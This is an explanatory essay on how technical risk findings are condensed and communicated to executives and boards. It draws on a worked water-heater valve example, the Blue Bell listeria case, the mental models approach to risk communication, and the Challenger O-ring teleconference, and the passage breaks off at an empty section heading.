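# Communicating technical risk findings to executives and boards

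## How a technical finding reaches executives and boards

Communicating technical risk means explaining what specialists have learned about a danger to the people who must decide whether to go ahead despite it. Those people are often not specialists. The NASA managers who chose to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in 1986 could not repeat the tests behind the advice they got, so they acted on summaries. The heads of companies that now release AI models are in the same position. Most of what is known about how such summaries go wrong comes from accident inquiries and lawsuits, so there is much more evidence about failures than about the many times a short memo worked.

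### Finding, recommendation and decision

A technical finding is what a test or analysis showed, with the conditions under which it was true. Suppose a company plans to sell a new household water heater. Its relief valve must open before the pressure in the tank reaches 7 bar, because the tank can burst if the thermostat fails and the valve sticks. The test team's finding is that two of 40 valves stuck after being aged to the equivalent of ten years' service. A recommendation is what specialists advise doing in light of the findings, such as waiting until more valves have been tested. The decision-maker is the executive, committee or board with authority to act on the recommendation.

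Normally the people who ran the test own the finding, and the head of engineering or of safety owns the recommendation. It is worth keeping the two separate because a recommendation also involves a judgment about costs. Two engineers can agree that two valves stuck and still disagree about whether to wait, since waiting costs money and they may weigh that cost differently. A sales director is entitled to dispute the cost but not the count, and if one sentence combines the count with the advice, it is hard to tell which she is disputing.

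Some organisations separate authority over technical requirements from responsibility for cost and schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, objected that NASA's shuttle programme controlled both, including waivers of the technical requirements. The investigators preferred the US Navy's submarine safety programme, where a programme manager cannot change a requirement without approval from the organisation that owns it. They also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that sends the Air Force a formal letter when it has independently verified that a rocket is ready. They credited its involvement with a launch failure rate of 2.9 percent, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. That comparison is suggestive at best, since military and commercial launches also differ in other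 ways.

To describe the risk a finding poses, analysts need to estimate both likelihood (how probable a harm is over a stated period) and impact (how bad the harm would be). A stuck valve is harmful only if the thermostat also fails. If 100,000 ten-year-old heaters are in use and the thermostat fails in one in a thousand each year, 100 tanks a year depend on the valve. If 5 percent of valves stick, independently of the thermostat, about five tanks a year reach a dangerous pressure. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the expected harm, which is useful for comparing risks but doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A one-in-ten chance of losing £1 million and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing £1 billion have the same expected loss, £100,000, but only the £1 billion loss would be likely to bankrupt the company.

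### Executives run, boards oversee

Executives run the organisation from day to day, and a board of directors oversees them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies, says boards should monitor management, oversee the risk management system, and specify the types and amount of risk the company will accept. In some countries, a single board includes both executives and outside (non-executive) directors, while in others a supervisory board with no executives sits above a management board of executives. NASA has no company board, and senior managers made its shuttle decisions.

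Directors are legally expected to act on a fully informed basis. The OECD interprets this to mean that good practice is for directors to satisfy themselves that the company's main information and compliance systems are fundamentally sound, which is manageable for a part-time board. A director needs to know whether a bad valve test result would reach her, but she isn't expected to rerun the test.

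A technical finding usually reaches a company's outside directors only through management. The board may meet once a month or once a quarter, and its outside members are mostly elsewhere between meetings. In Britain, the company secretary, the officer who supports the board, helps gather the information for its papers, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance*. But that information comes from the executives the board is supposed to oversee. An executive with doubts can walk down to the laboratory, while a director has only the paper and whoever management brought to the meeting. The OECD therefore recommends ways for information to reach the board without going through management, including internal auditors with direct access to the board and a confidential contact point for employees who want to report unethical or illegal behaviour.

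### Why anyone condenses at all

Condensation is any step that replaces detailed results with something shorter, such as a score, colour, label or summary. Accident investigators tend to criticise it, often with reason, but someone has to do it because directors work under "constraints on time and knowledge", as the FRC put it in an older version of the British code. If nobody condenses a 200-page test report for a director who has twenty minutes for the whole agenda, she will do it herself by skipping parts of the report.

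Full detail can also hide a danger. By the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's count, NASA's list of critical shuttle parts tracked 5,396 hazards. For 4,222 of them, failure would mean the loss of the vehicle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those and had left more than a third of the waivers unreviewed for ten years. The heat protection whose failure destroyed Columbia was on the list, among thousands of other entries. The list was kept in information systems that only trained users could work properly, and a manager could not have used them to find out which risks were growing.

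### One result on its way up

When people condense a finding, it matters which details they drop. At the water-heater company, the test team ran 32 valves in soft water and only eight in hard water, because the hard-water rig holds eight. Both stuck valves came from the hard-water group. The team leader suspects a bad batch. One engineer thinks limescale is the cause, expects the problem in any valve of this design, and wants to test 30 more.

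| Level | What its members write | What they have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Test team | "Soft water: 32 of 32 opened. Hard water: 6 of 8 opened, 2 stuck. Cause disputed; one of us asks for 30 more hard-water tests." | The raw pressure readings |
| Department head | "38 of 40 valves passed (95%). Two failures in hard water, probably a bad batch. I recommend proceeding while we investigate." | The size of each group, the engineer's dissent, the request for more tests |
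| Executive | "Relief valve: 95% pass. Minor batch issue, fix in hand. On course for spring." | The hard water, the number of valves tested, the word "probably" |
| Board (minutes) | "Safety testing satisfactory. Launch approved." | That any valve failed |

Almost no one here wrote anything plainly false. The executive came closest with "minor batch issue", which states the team leader's guess as a fact. No one needed a motive to mislead, since each writer was being brief, as the next reader wanted.

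The most damaging loss of information came early, in the seemingly harmless step of pooling the two groups, which gives a failure rate of 5 percent. The rate in hard water was two in eight, or 25 percent. If six in ten customers have hard water, 60 of the 100 tanks a year that depend on the valve will be in hard-water areas. At a 25 percent failure rate, the valve would fail in 15 of them, three times the earlier estimate.

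Even the estimate of 15 is very uncertain, meaning the true number could be far from it, because the sample was only eight. A standard 95 percent interval for two failures in eight extends from about 3 percent to 65 percent, or from 2 dangerous tanks a year to 39. The clean soft-water result is also weaker than it looks. Even if the true failure rate were 9 percent, 32 valves in a row would still open about one time in twenty. Nobody above the department head could have worked this out, because the version they saw no longer included the sizes of the two groups.

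### Three ways the message fails

When a decision goes wrong, people say that "the board didn't know". That can mean that someone had the finding and never passed it on, that someone passed it on in distorted form, or that the decision-maker received it accurately but misread it. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

According to the plaintiff in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell did not tell the board about positive tests for listeria, a bacterium that killed three people in this case. Chief Justice Strine (2019) set out the allegations in the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling. The company had five positive tests in 2013 and ten more in 2014, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings contain no report of any of them. The only mention of sanitation that year was an executive's remark in September that a recent outside audit "went well". The board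 met on 19 February 2015, after Texas health officials had also found listeria in Blue Bell samples, and again did not discuss it. The directors heard of a problem only after a limited recall began four days later.

A lower court had dismissed the claim against the directors. It reasoned that a reporting system existed because executives reported to the board on operations, and that the plaintiff was only complaining that the system had worked poorly. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for overseeing the company's central risks, and then monitor it. *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the court as finding that the directors had acted in bad faith. This overstates the opinion, which held only that the alleged facts, taken as true at that early stage, supported such an inference.

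Distortion is harder to spot than a missing report, because executives still receive something. On flights before the Columbia accident, foam insulation had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank and hit the vehicle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA staff entered a strike on the heat protection in the problem-reporting database only if someone had formally declared it an "in-flight anomaly". A manager who consulted the database therefore got a correct count of declared anomalies but learned far too little about the trend. Presenters add to the distortion when they shorten a finding. Engineers' 40-minute briefing on the damage to Columbia became a three-minute item by the time it reached the mission's managers.

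Managers misread a technical risk at the review for the shuttle flight before Columbia's last. Foam had struck a booster on the mission before that, and nobody challenged the argument for flying anyway. After foam hit Columbia, the chair of the mission management team went back to that argument and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. The earlier reviewers could have noticed its weakness. Misreading was not the only problem, though, because the presenters had restated old assessments instead of asking why the foam came off.

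To tell these failures apart afterwards, an investigator needs the laboratory reports and e-mails that show what specialists knew and when, every version of the memo or board paper, and the minutes, recordings and questions that show what the decision-makers believed. If the laboratory reports contain the finding and nothing sent upward does, nobody passed it on. If the board paper contains it in a weaker or altered form, someone distorted it, and reading the drafts in order will show at which stage. If the paper was sound and the directors' stated reasons contradict it, they misread it. When it is unclear whether the finding was distorted or misread, a fair test is whether a competent reader with only that document would have reached the right view. The phrase "95% pass" fails this test, even if the director who read it was inattentive.

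These records are not equally reliable. Minutes are short, so the absence of a discussion from them is weak evidence that it never happened. The Blue Bell plaintiff could rely on them because the court had to draw reasonable inferences in his favour. Recordings are much better. The Columbia investigators had tapes of the management meetings and could hear the chair hurrying towards the conclusion that the flight was not in danger. Minutes would probably have recorded only the conclusion. Memories collected after an accident are the least reliable, because by then every witness knows the outcome.

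### What a decision-maker needs

Whatever its length, a risk report has to give the decision-maker:

- the choice to be made, and by when;
- the likelihood and size of the harm, for a stated population and period;
- the strength of the evidence, including how much of it there is, under what conditions it holds, and who disagrees;
- the alternatives, including partial ones and delay;
- what would change the advice.

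Writers most often skip the last item, though it may be the most useful one to a reader who cannot check the analysis. A director who cannot judge whether eight valves are enough can still ask whether anyone is looking for the result that would reverse the advice.

None of this takes much room. The water-heater board could have had the following in place of "95% pass":

> We are asking you to choose between a full launch in March and a ten-week delay. Two of eight aged relief valves stuck in hard water, which six in ten of our customers have. None of the 32 tested in soft water stuck. If a quarter stick in hard-water homes, we expect about 15 dangerous pressure build-ups a year for every 100,000 ten-year-old heaters, any of which could burst a tank. Because eight valves is a small sample, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 39. Our engineers disagree about the cause. Thirty more hard-water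 tests would take the ten weeks, and we advise selling in soft-water areas in the meantime. If none of the thirty sticks and we trace the two failures to one batch, we will advise a full launch.

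## Finding out what decision-makers already believe

A memo can contain everything a director needs and still mislead her, because she will interpret it based on what she already believes. If she assumes that engineers keep testing a product until nothing more can go wrong, she will take "two valves stuck" to mean a problem that someone is about to fix. Psychologists call a person's beliefs about how something happens a mental model, which usually mixes facts, mistakes, guesses and value judgments.

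Writers seldom find out what their readers already believe. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, a chapter of their book *Risk Communication*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complained that communicators typically ask technical experts what people should hear, then send the draft for approval to staff or expert committees who may know very little about the readers. Their alternative, the mental models approach, starts by comparing what experts know with what the audience believes. They developed it for members of the public facing hazards such as radon, but a company can use a shorter version for its board.

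### From the experts' diagram to a tested message

The method has five steps. The first is to draw an influence diagram, which shows the factors that affect how a decision turns out. An arrow runs from one factor to another wherever knowing the first should change a prediction of the second. A small one for the water heater might look like this:

```
where we sell --> water hardness --+
                                   |
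manufacturing batch ---------------+--> valve sticks --+
                                   |                   |
years in service ------------------+                   +--> tank bursts --> injuries

|
thermostat fails --------------------------------------+
```

"Where we sell" is the company's decision, and the other entries are things it can't fully control or predict. An arrow can mean that one entry helps predict another, even if it doesn't cause it. For example, a batch number can't make a valve stick, but a valve from a bad batch is more likely to. Analysts can build the diagram by interviewing experts or, more cheaply, by working from published research. *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors of people exposed to diesel exhaust* used published research.

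The second step is to interview members of the audience, starting with open questions. Survey questions reveal information through their wording and leave people little room to raise their own ideas. The interviewers for *Investing in a good pair of wellies*, a study of how non-experts interpret climate terms, therefore began by asking people which three words or phrases came to mind when they thought about adapting to climate change. Ten to fifteen interviewees should be enough if they differ from one another, according to guidance followed in *Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science (COVCOM Study)*.

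A dozen interviews can show that a mistaken belief exists but not whether 5 percent or 50 percent of the audience holds it. The third step is therefore to use a structured questionnaire to ask a larger sample about the beliefs from the interviews.

The fourth step is to draft the message. Morgan and colleagues warn that interviews and questionnaires usually turn up many more errors than a message of modest length can correct, so the writer has to set priorities. A reasonable test is whether correcting the error could change the decision. Learning that limescale isn't a kind of rust wouldn't change a director's vote, but learning that the tank has no second relief valve might.

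Sometimes the comparison shows that the experts are missing something. In Kenya, food-safety specialists wanted poultry farmers to dip carcasses in disinfectant and didn't understand why they refused. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, explain that consumers didn't want to buy disinfected birds because they feared the chemicals. The right response was to add the consumers' fear to the diagram.

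The last step is to test the draft on people like its intended readers and revise it. The simplest test is a think-aloud, in which someone reads the draft and says whatever comes to mind. This can reveal sentences the reader misunderstands and information she looked for but didn't find.

### The radon brochures

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Homeowners can readily fix the problem, but Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recall that many people interviewed by researchers thought radon was a long-lasting contaminant, like the chemicals at a toxic waste site. Someone who thinks her house is permanently contaminated has little reason to test it. A specialist asked to list the most important facts about radon might well have put the cancer risk first and frightened these people without giving them a reason to act.

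Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) used the approach in *Designing Risk Communications* to choose the content and structure of new radon brochures. In a desk comparison, the new brochures covered about the same material as seven others but were better organised.

Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, tested new brochures on undergraduates, randomly assigning them to read a new brochure, read an existing one, or do a filler task. The main measure was 58 true-or-false statements covering common misconceptions and points that experts considered important. Students could answer "true", "maybe true", "don't know", "maybe false" or "false", so the researchers could tell a confident error from a guess. The study also used seven multiple-choice questions on health effects, detection and repair, along with recall questions, practical problems and a think-aloud.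 Readers of the new brochures did better on knowledge and commented more favourably on what they had read.

That result comes from *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review that records the direction of each effect but not its size. The reviewers also point out that tests of this kind are biased when the same researchers write the message and the exam, because they tend to ask about what their own message contains. Students are also a poor substitute for homeowners, who have a house to protect.

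The wider evidence is thin. The reviewers found more than 100 published applications of the approach, but only 12 involved writing a message and testing it. Five of the 12 assigned people at random. All 12 reported some benefit, though studies that found none may have gone unpublished.

The reviewers considered two trials the strongest in design, and neither found a significant advantage in knowledge. One compared two brochures on contraception for young women in Germany and found no difference in attitudes or intentions either. In the other, American researchers showed adolescent girls a video about sexually transmitted disease and gave control groups the same information in a brochure or book. The control groups learned about as much, but were twice as likely to have a disease diagnosed later. This is the most impressive result in the review, and it shows that testing only knowledge can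 miss an important benefit. But because the groups also differed in medium, the benefit may have come from the video format rather than the research into what the girls believed.

Together, the trials modestly support the whole procedure. The stronger reason to ask readers what they believe is that it uncovers misconceptions, like the one about radon, that editing the text would not have uncovered.

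### Adapting the method to a board of ten

An analyst can realistically expect two or three twenty-minute interviews with directors, and should pick people likely to think differently from one another, such as the chair of the risk committee, a director with no technical background, and the newest board member.

Three interviews will miss some of what directors believe. If five of the ten directors share a misconception, interviews with three chosen at random have a one-in-twelve chance of missing it. If only two hold it, the chance is nearly one in two. The company secretary can reduce this risk by sending all ten directors three or four statements to mark from "true" to "false", using the same five answers as the radon students. The board is small enough to ask everyone, so no statistical estimate is needed.

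Useful interview questions include:

- What do you expect us to ask the board to decide?
- How could one of these heaters hurt someone?
- What do you think stops that from happening?
- If you read that the heater had passed all its tests, what would you take that to mean?
- What might the tests have missed?
- What would you need to hear before you voted to wait?

The fourth question introduces the company's own phrase, so it should come after the director has described the danger in her own words. When an answer is vague, the interviewer should ask her to say more. The interviewer shouldn't correct her, because once corrected she will start trying to give the right answers.

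Interviews before a vote can look like lobbying, and an executive may dislike her staff bypassing her to speak to the board. The analyst should therefore arrange them through the chair or the company secretary, ask directors what they understand and not how they will vote, and avoid discussing the test results. An analyst who learns that directors hold a comforting false belief can also exploit it by not correcting it. Keeping the interview notes on file with the board paper makes this easier to detect.

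### When "passed all tests" sounds like "safe"

Suppose the water-heater company delays its launch, traces both stuck valves to one faulty batch, and tests in hard water 30 valves from other batches, none of which sticks. The department head wants to tell the board that the valve has "passed all tests", which is true of the new round. Before he does, an analyst asks three directors what the phrase would mean to them.

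The first, a former finance director, says it means the heater is safe. When asked why, she says an outside laboratory must have certified it, much as an auditor signs off accounts. In fact, the company's own engineers designed and ran the tests.

The second also says "safe", but he means the valve won't stick. Thirty successes are too few to show that, just as the 32 in soft water were. He used to run a property company, and when the analyst asks what the tests might have missed, he mentions that landlords often keep a heater for fifteen years or more. The engineers had aged the valves to the equivalent of ten years because they assumed owners would replace the heater by then.

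The third director, an engineer, says the phrase means nothing to her until she knows how many valves there were and what counted as a pass.

The first two directors would have said yes if the analyst had asked only whether they understood "passed all tests". But they had different misunderstandings, which need different corrections. The second director also knew something that belonged in the experts' diagram, where the engineers had drawn an arrow from years in service to sticking valves but had the wrong number of years.

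The analyst writes a new draft and asks the head of human resources, who has had nothing to do with the project, to read it aloud and comment as she goes. At "valves aged to ten years" she says she is impressed that the company spent ten years on testing. At the end she asks whether the engineers want to launch or not, since their advice is buried in the fourth paragraph. The next version begins:

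> We advise a full launch. All 30 valves in our new hard-water tests opened, and we traced the two earlier failures to one faulty batch, which we have scrapped. Because we tested only 30 valves, as many as one in ten could still stick, which would mean about six dangerous pressure build-ups a year in hard-water homes for every 100,000 ten-year-old heaters. Our own engineers designed and ran the tests, and no outside body has checked them. We wore the valves down in the laboratory to match ten years of use. Some landlords keep heaters longer, and we have no results for older valves, so we will tell owners to replace the valve after ten years.

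The board should judge whether six build-ups a year is acceptable, so the word "safe" doesn't appear. The presenter should still check in the meeting that directors have understood, since seven of them weren't interviewed.

### Should experts simply choose the facts?

Many engineers would find all this excessive. They know which facts determine whether a tank bursts, and directors pay them for that knowledge. On this view, the experts should rank the facts by their effect on the outcome and put the top five in the paper. This takes little work, and it gives every director the same information in a form she can compare with last year's paper. It also keeps the writer from shaping the paper to suit the board's prejudices. And the mental models approach relies heavily on experts too, since their diagram determines what counts as an error.

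But a ranking of facts about valves can't include what readers wrongly assume about testing. Nobody at the water-heater company would have listed "we ran the tests ourselves" among the five most important facts, because everyone there already knew it. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff cite a well-established psychological finding that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and do so more when their backgrounds differ more. Engineers, for example, differ in background from part-time directors with careers in finance or property.

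The trials don't settle the argument, because researchers rarely said how the content of the comparison material was chosen. The new messages may have beaten a careful expert ranking or a careless one. Experts are still the right people to judge which facts would change the decision, and interviews are for finding facts the experts left out. If the decision is due tonight, the experts' ranking will have to do, perhaps after one call to a director.

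Making the briefing paper as short as possible to save time would be a mistake. *Communicating radon risk effectively* reports a study in which a panel of 2,300 homeowners each received one of six explanations of their radon risk: four experimental booklets, the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide for citizens, and a single-page fact sheet. The researchers measured what people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched the radon level in their own home, and whether they felt able to decide what to do. The fact sheet performed poorly. One poor fact sheet doesn't show that every one-page memo will fail, but a study of homeowners reading about their own houses is better evidence than a study of students.

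### Disputed diagrams and busy readers

Experts often disagree about the diagram they are asked to draw in the first step. At the water-heater company, the team leader originally blamed the batch and one engineer blamed hard water. The analyst should draw both arrows and mark them as disputed, so that the board can see which test would settle the matter. Bostrom (1997) points out in *Risk Perceptions* that even when experts agree on every probability and every harm, they can rank risks differently, because some look at the worst outcome and others at the average loss. She also cites a survey in which university scientists saw greater risks in nuclear power and radioactive waste than scientists who worked as business consultants did. A company that consults only its own staff when building its diagram may therefore leave out a respectable opinion.

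Evidence about executives is also very limited. None of the 12 tested messages was for a company board. The nearest case concerned chemical hazards in small British firms, where only 7 to 12 percent of the postal questionnaires came back, even though the researchers offered money. They suspected that firms with thin profit margins spent little on safety and had little interest in surveys about it.

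In *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* (2025), the researchers replaced the interviews with written questionnaires because the staff had so little time. They used open questions first and then multiple choice. Directors might prefer questionnaires too, but the analyst couldn't ask follow-up questions. Two of the three directors at the water-heater company would have written "safe", and the analyst could not have found out that they meant different things.

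## Arguing from the data: the Challenger teleconference

An analyst who knows what her audience believes still has to persuade them, sometimes within hours and when they want to go ahead. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued that the next morning would be too cold to launch Challenger. They were right, but their managers overruled them. A seal in the right-hand booster failed and all seven astronauts died. The fullest record of the argument is the testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

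### A rubber seal in the cold

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Workers assembled the field joints between segments at the launch site. At each field joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, gas pressure pushed the primary ring into the gap to seal it. The secondary ring was there in case the primary leaked.

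A test in 1977 showed that the pressure also bent the joint, widening the gap just when the ring had to fill it. The ring therefore had to spring outwards within a fraction of a second. Thiokol estimated that the secondary ring would work as a backup for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, would be less likely to work over the next 160, and would have only a slight chance of working after that. If the primary ring sealed too slowly, the joint could leak after the backup had become unreliable.

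Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, compared sealing a joint with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He had inspected the boosters from a January 1985 flight that followed an exceptional cold spell in Florida. Its O-rings were at an estimated 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet. In two field joints, hot gas had got past the primary ring before it sealed and turned the grease behind it black. Engineers call this blow-by. It greatly speeds up erosion, in which hot gas burns away part of a ring.

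Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson then squeezed an O-ring between two plates and moved the plates slightly apart, as the joint would. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when he stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineering managers thought these results too sensitive to release, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, though the company reported them to NASA that August. The results were hard to interpret because the test lacked the gas pressure that helps a ring seal in a real booster.

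### From "don't launch" to "launch"

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. One of them, Robert Ebeling, phoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center. McDonald told him to bring in Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, because he wanted the engineers, not the programme managers, to decide on a safe launch temperature.

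At 5.45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol held a first call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and suggested waiting until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, understood this as advice to delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

More than 30 people joined the second call, at 8.45 p.m. The Rogers Commission was later surprised to discover that no one had thought to invite NASA's safety staff. Thiokol had faxed its charts, some of them handwritten, and the engineers who had made them took turns presenting. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past O-rings the previous October, on a flight with rings at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak at 53°F had been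 much worse. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, argued that the charts didn't change the existing case for flying, which was that one working ring was enough. He also objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, since it might ground the shuttle until April. He later testified that he might have said something about April but doubted that anyone in Utah heard it.

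Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's manager for the boosters, at first backed his engineers. Then he asked for five minutes off the line, and the company's private discussion lasted about 30 minutes. Thompson sketched the joint and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, and each stopped when he saw he wasn't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then agreed to launch. They reasoned that a primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary didn't.

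At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation, calling the data inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke. NASA's managers had not heard the private discussion, so they didn't know that the engineers still objected. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing against the launch and said he wouldn't want to be the person explaining it to a board of inquiry.

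### What senior managers never heard

Two levels of management above Reinartz and Mulloy had authority over the launch. Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore was in charge of space flight at NASA headquarters. Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11.30 p.m. to tell him that rough seas might delay the recovery of the boosters, but they didn't mention the dispute with Thiokol. Mulloy explained that the O-rings were a matter for his level, that he and his colleagues had settled the dispute, and that the launch broke no written rule. At 5 a.m. Reinartz and Mulloy told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it was resolved. Lucas was not in the chain that decided on launches, and he told neither Aldrich nor Moore.

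Earlier warnings had also failed to reach Aldrich and Moore. In July 1985, after a flight on which a secondary ring had eroded, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had fixed the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore had heard of the constraint or the waivers. Five days before Challenger flew, Marshall's problem-tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a clerical error.

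After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing for Marshall's managers included the finding that low temperature made blow-by more likely. The Rogers Commission found that the briefing was condensed for headquarters into a single chart, which described the risk as acceptable and didn't mention temperature.

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed managers would have launched, but two other episodes raise doubts. The launch director did testify that he would have waited for 53°F, though witnesses are bound to say such things after an accident. In August 1985, NASA headquarters received a briefing on O-ring erosion that the Commission considered detailed enough to require action before the next flight. The briefing itself recommended continuing to fly, and NASA did. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, told Aldrich it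 could not assure him that flying was safe, because ice on the launch pad might hit the vehicle. He went ahead after NASA's own engineers told him the ice would miss. Ice didn't cause the accident, but the episode shows that a warning could reach the right manager and still fail to stop a launch, especially if it was vague. A plain statement that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch would have been harder to discount.

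### Seven flights or 23

When the managers discussed temperature that night, they compared only the flights that had come back with damaged O-rings. There were seven with damage in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. In a plot of these seven, the damage seems to occur at any temperature. But such a plot can't show how often cold flights suffer damage, because it omits the flights that had none. The Commission made a second plot with all the flights, and the difference is striking:

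| Joint temperature at launch | Field joints damaged | No damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 flights | 0 flights |
| 66°F or above | 3 flights | 16 flights |

The Commission counted three incidents of O-ring damage in the 20 flights launched above about 65°F, but one of those flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody knows what condition their O-rings were in. Of the remaining 23 flights, seven had damage, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged ones only about once in 250 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

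The result also depends on whether damage to the nozzle joints is counted. These joints, where the nozzle attaches to the booster, also had O-rings, which were often damaged in warm weather. If they are included, damage occurred on all four cold flights and on ten of the 19 warm ones, a split like one that chance alone would produce about one time in nine. The nozzle joints had a more dependable secondary seal, which was a good reason to leave them out, but a presenter who does that should say so before someone in the audience brings them up.

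Before each flight, technicians tested the seals with compressed air. From February 1984 they used a higher pressure in the field joints, which could blow holes in the putty and let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights took place after this change, so the higher pressure might have caused the damage that the plot seems to link to cold. The Commission's table shows that, of the 15 flights after the change, all four cold ones had damaged field joints, as did two of the 11 warm ones. Damage was still more common on cold flights, though this comparison rests on fewer flights.

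### From damage to the chance of disaster

A method called logistic regression can turn this record into a probability. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

Here p is the chance of damage in any one field joint, t is the joint's temperature, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the past flights. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley applied the method to the 23 flights. Fitting the equation to the Commission's table gives a = 5.0 and b = −0.114, so each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 percent.

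Challenger's joints were at about 31°F when it launched. At that temperature the equation predicts damage in about five of the six field joints, with a 95 percent interval from one joint to all six. At 60°F it predicts damage in 0.8 joints on average, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.5. The interval for 31°F is wide because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of that temperature. It may still be too narrow, since it depends on the straight line continuing into colder weather and on the joints on one flight failing independently.

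Seven flights had survived damage, so damage did not always lead to disaster. Dalal and colleagues therefore multiplied the chance of damage by the chances of the further steps that would destroy the shuttle, ending with the failure of the secondary ring. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13 percent at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F. These figures are much less certain than the estimates of damage, because no secondary ring in a field joint had failed in flight. Still, they suggest that waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the danger.

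### Could one graph have stopped the launch?

Tufte (1997), in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, blamed the charts. He argued that Thiokol's engineers had the right theory, but none of their 13 charts showed temperature and damage together for all the flights. They discussed blow-by on only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F, which invited the objection that warm rings leaked too. Tufte drew the scatterplot he thought they should have shown, with each flight's damage score plotted against temperature and the forecast of 26–29°F marked far to the left of any earlier launch. He believed nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had shown it.

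Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) replied in *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger*. Boisjoly had presented some of the charts himself, so he knew what the engineers had been thinking but was also defending his own work.

Their main objection is that the engineers couldn't have drawn the graph. They had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two past flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches, along with other data, but received none of it. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, because a ring warms and cools more slowly than the air around it. On the cold flight of January 1985, the air was at 64°F at launch and the rings were at 53°F.

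They also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong effect. His score adds together erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers feared that a cold ring wouldn't seal at all. For them, the important difference between the flights at 53°F and 75°F was how much gas got through. After the colder flight, jet-black grease covered 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of another's. After the warmer flight, the grease was light grey and covered only 30 to 40 degrees.

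Finally, they say that Tufte mixed ring temperatures for those two flights with air temperatures for the rest. On a scale of air temperatures alone, the worst flight would move from 53°F to 64°F, much closer to the undamaged flights. The objection may also apply to the Commission. Its table gives a joint temperature for every flight, so either someone calculated the missing joint temperatures after the accident or the Commission also mixed ring and air temperatures.

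Robison and colleagues argue persuasively that it is unfair to call the engineers incompetent for not graphing data they didn't have. Their claim that better data would have made no difference is less convincing. On the afternoon before the launch, McDonald's host at Kennedy got that day's temperature history with one phone call, so past air temperatures may not have been hard to find. A graph of all the flights would also have answered the objection Boisjoly remembered hearing during the teleconference, which was about the 75°F flight.

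A graph showing that cold made damage more likely would still not have rebutted Mulloy's argument, because he already accepted that primary rings might suffer damage and was relying on one ring to hold. He could also cite two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Tufte's claim that the right graph would have stopped the launch is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

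### How burned rings became normal

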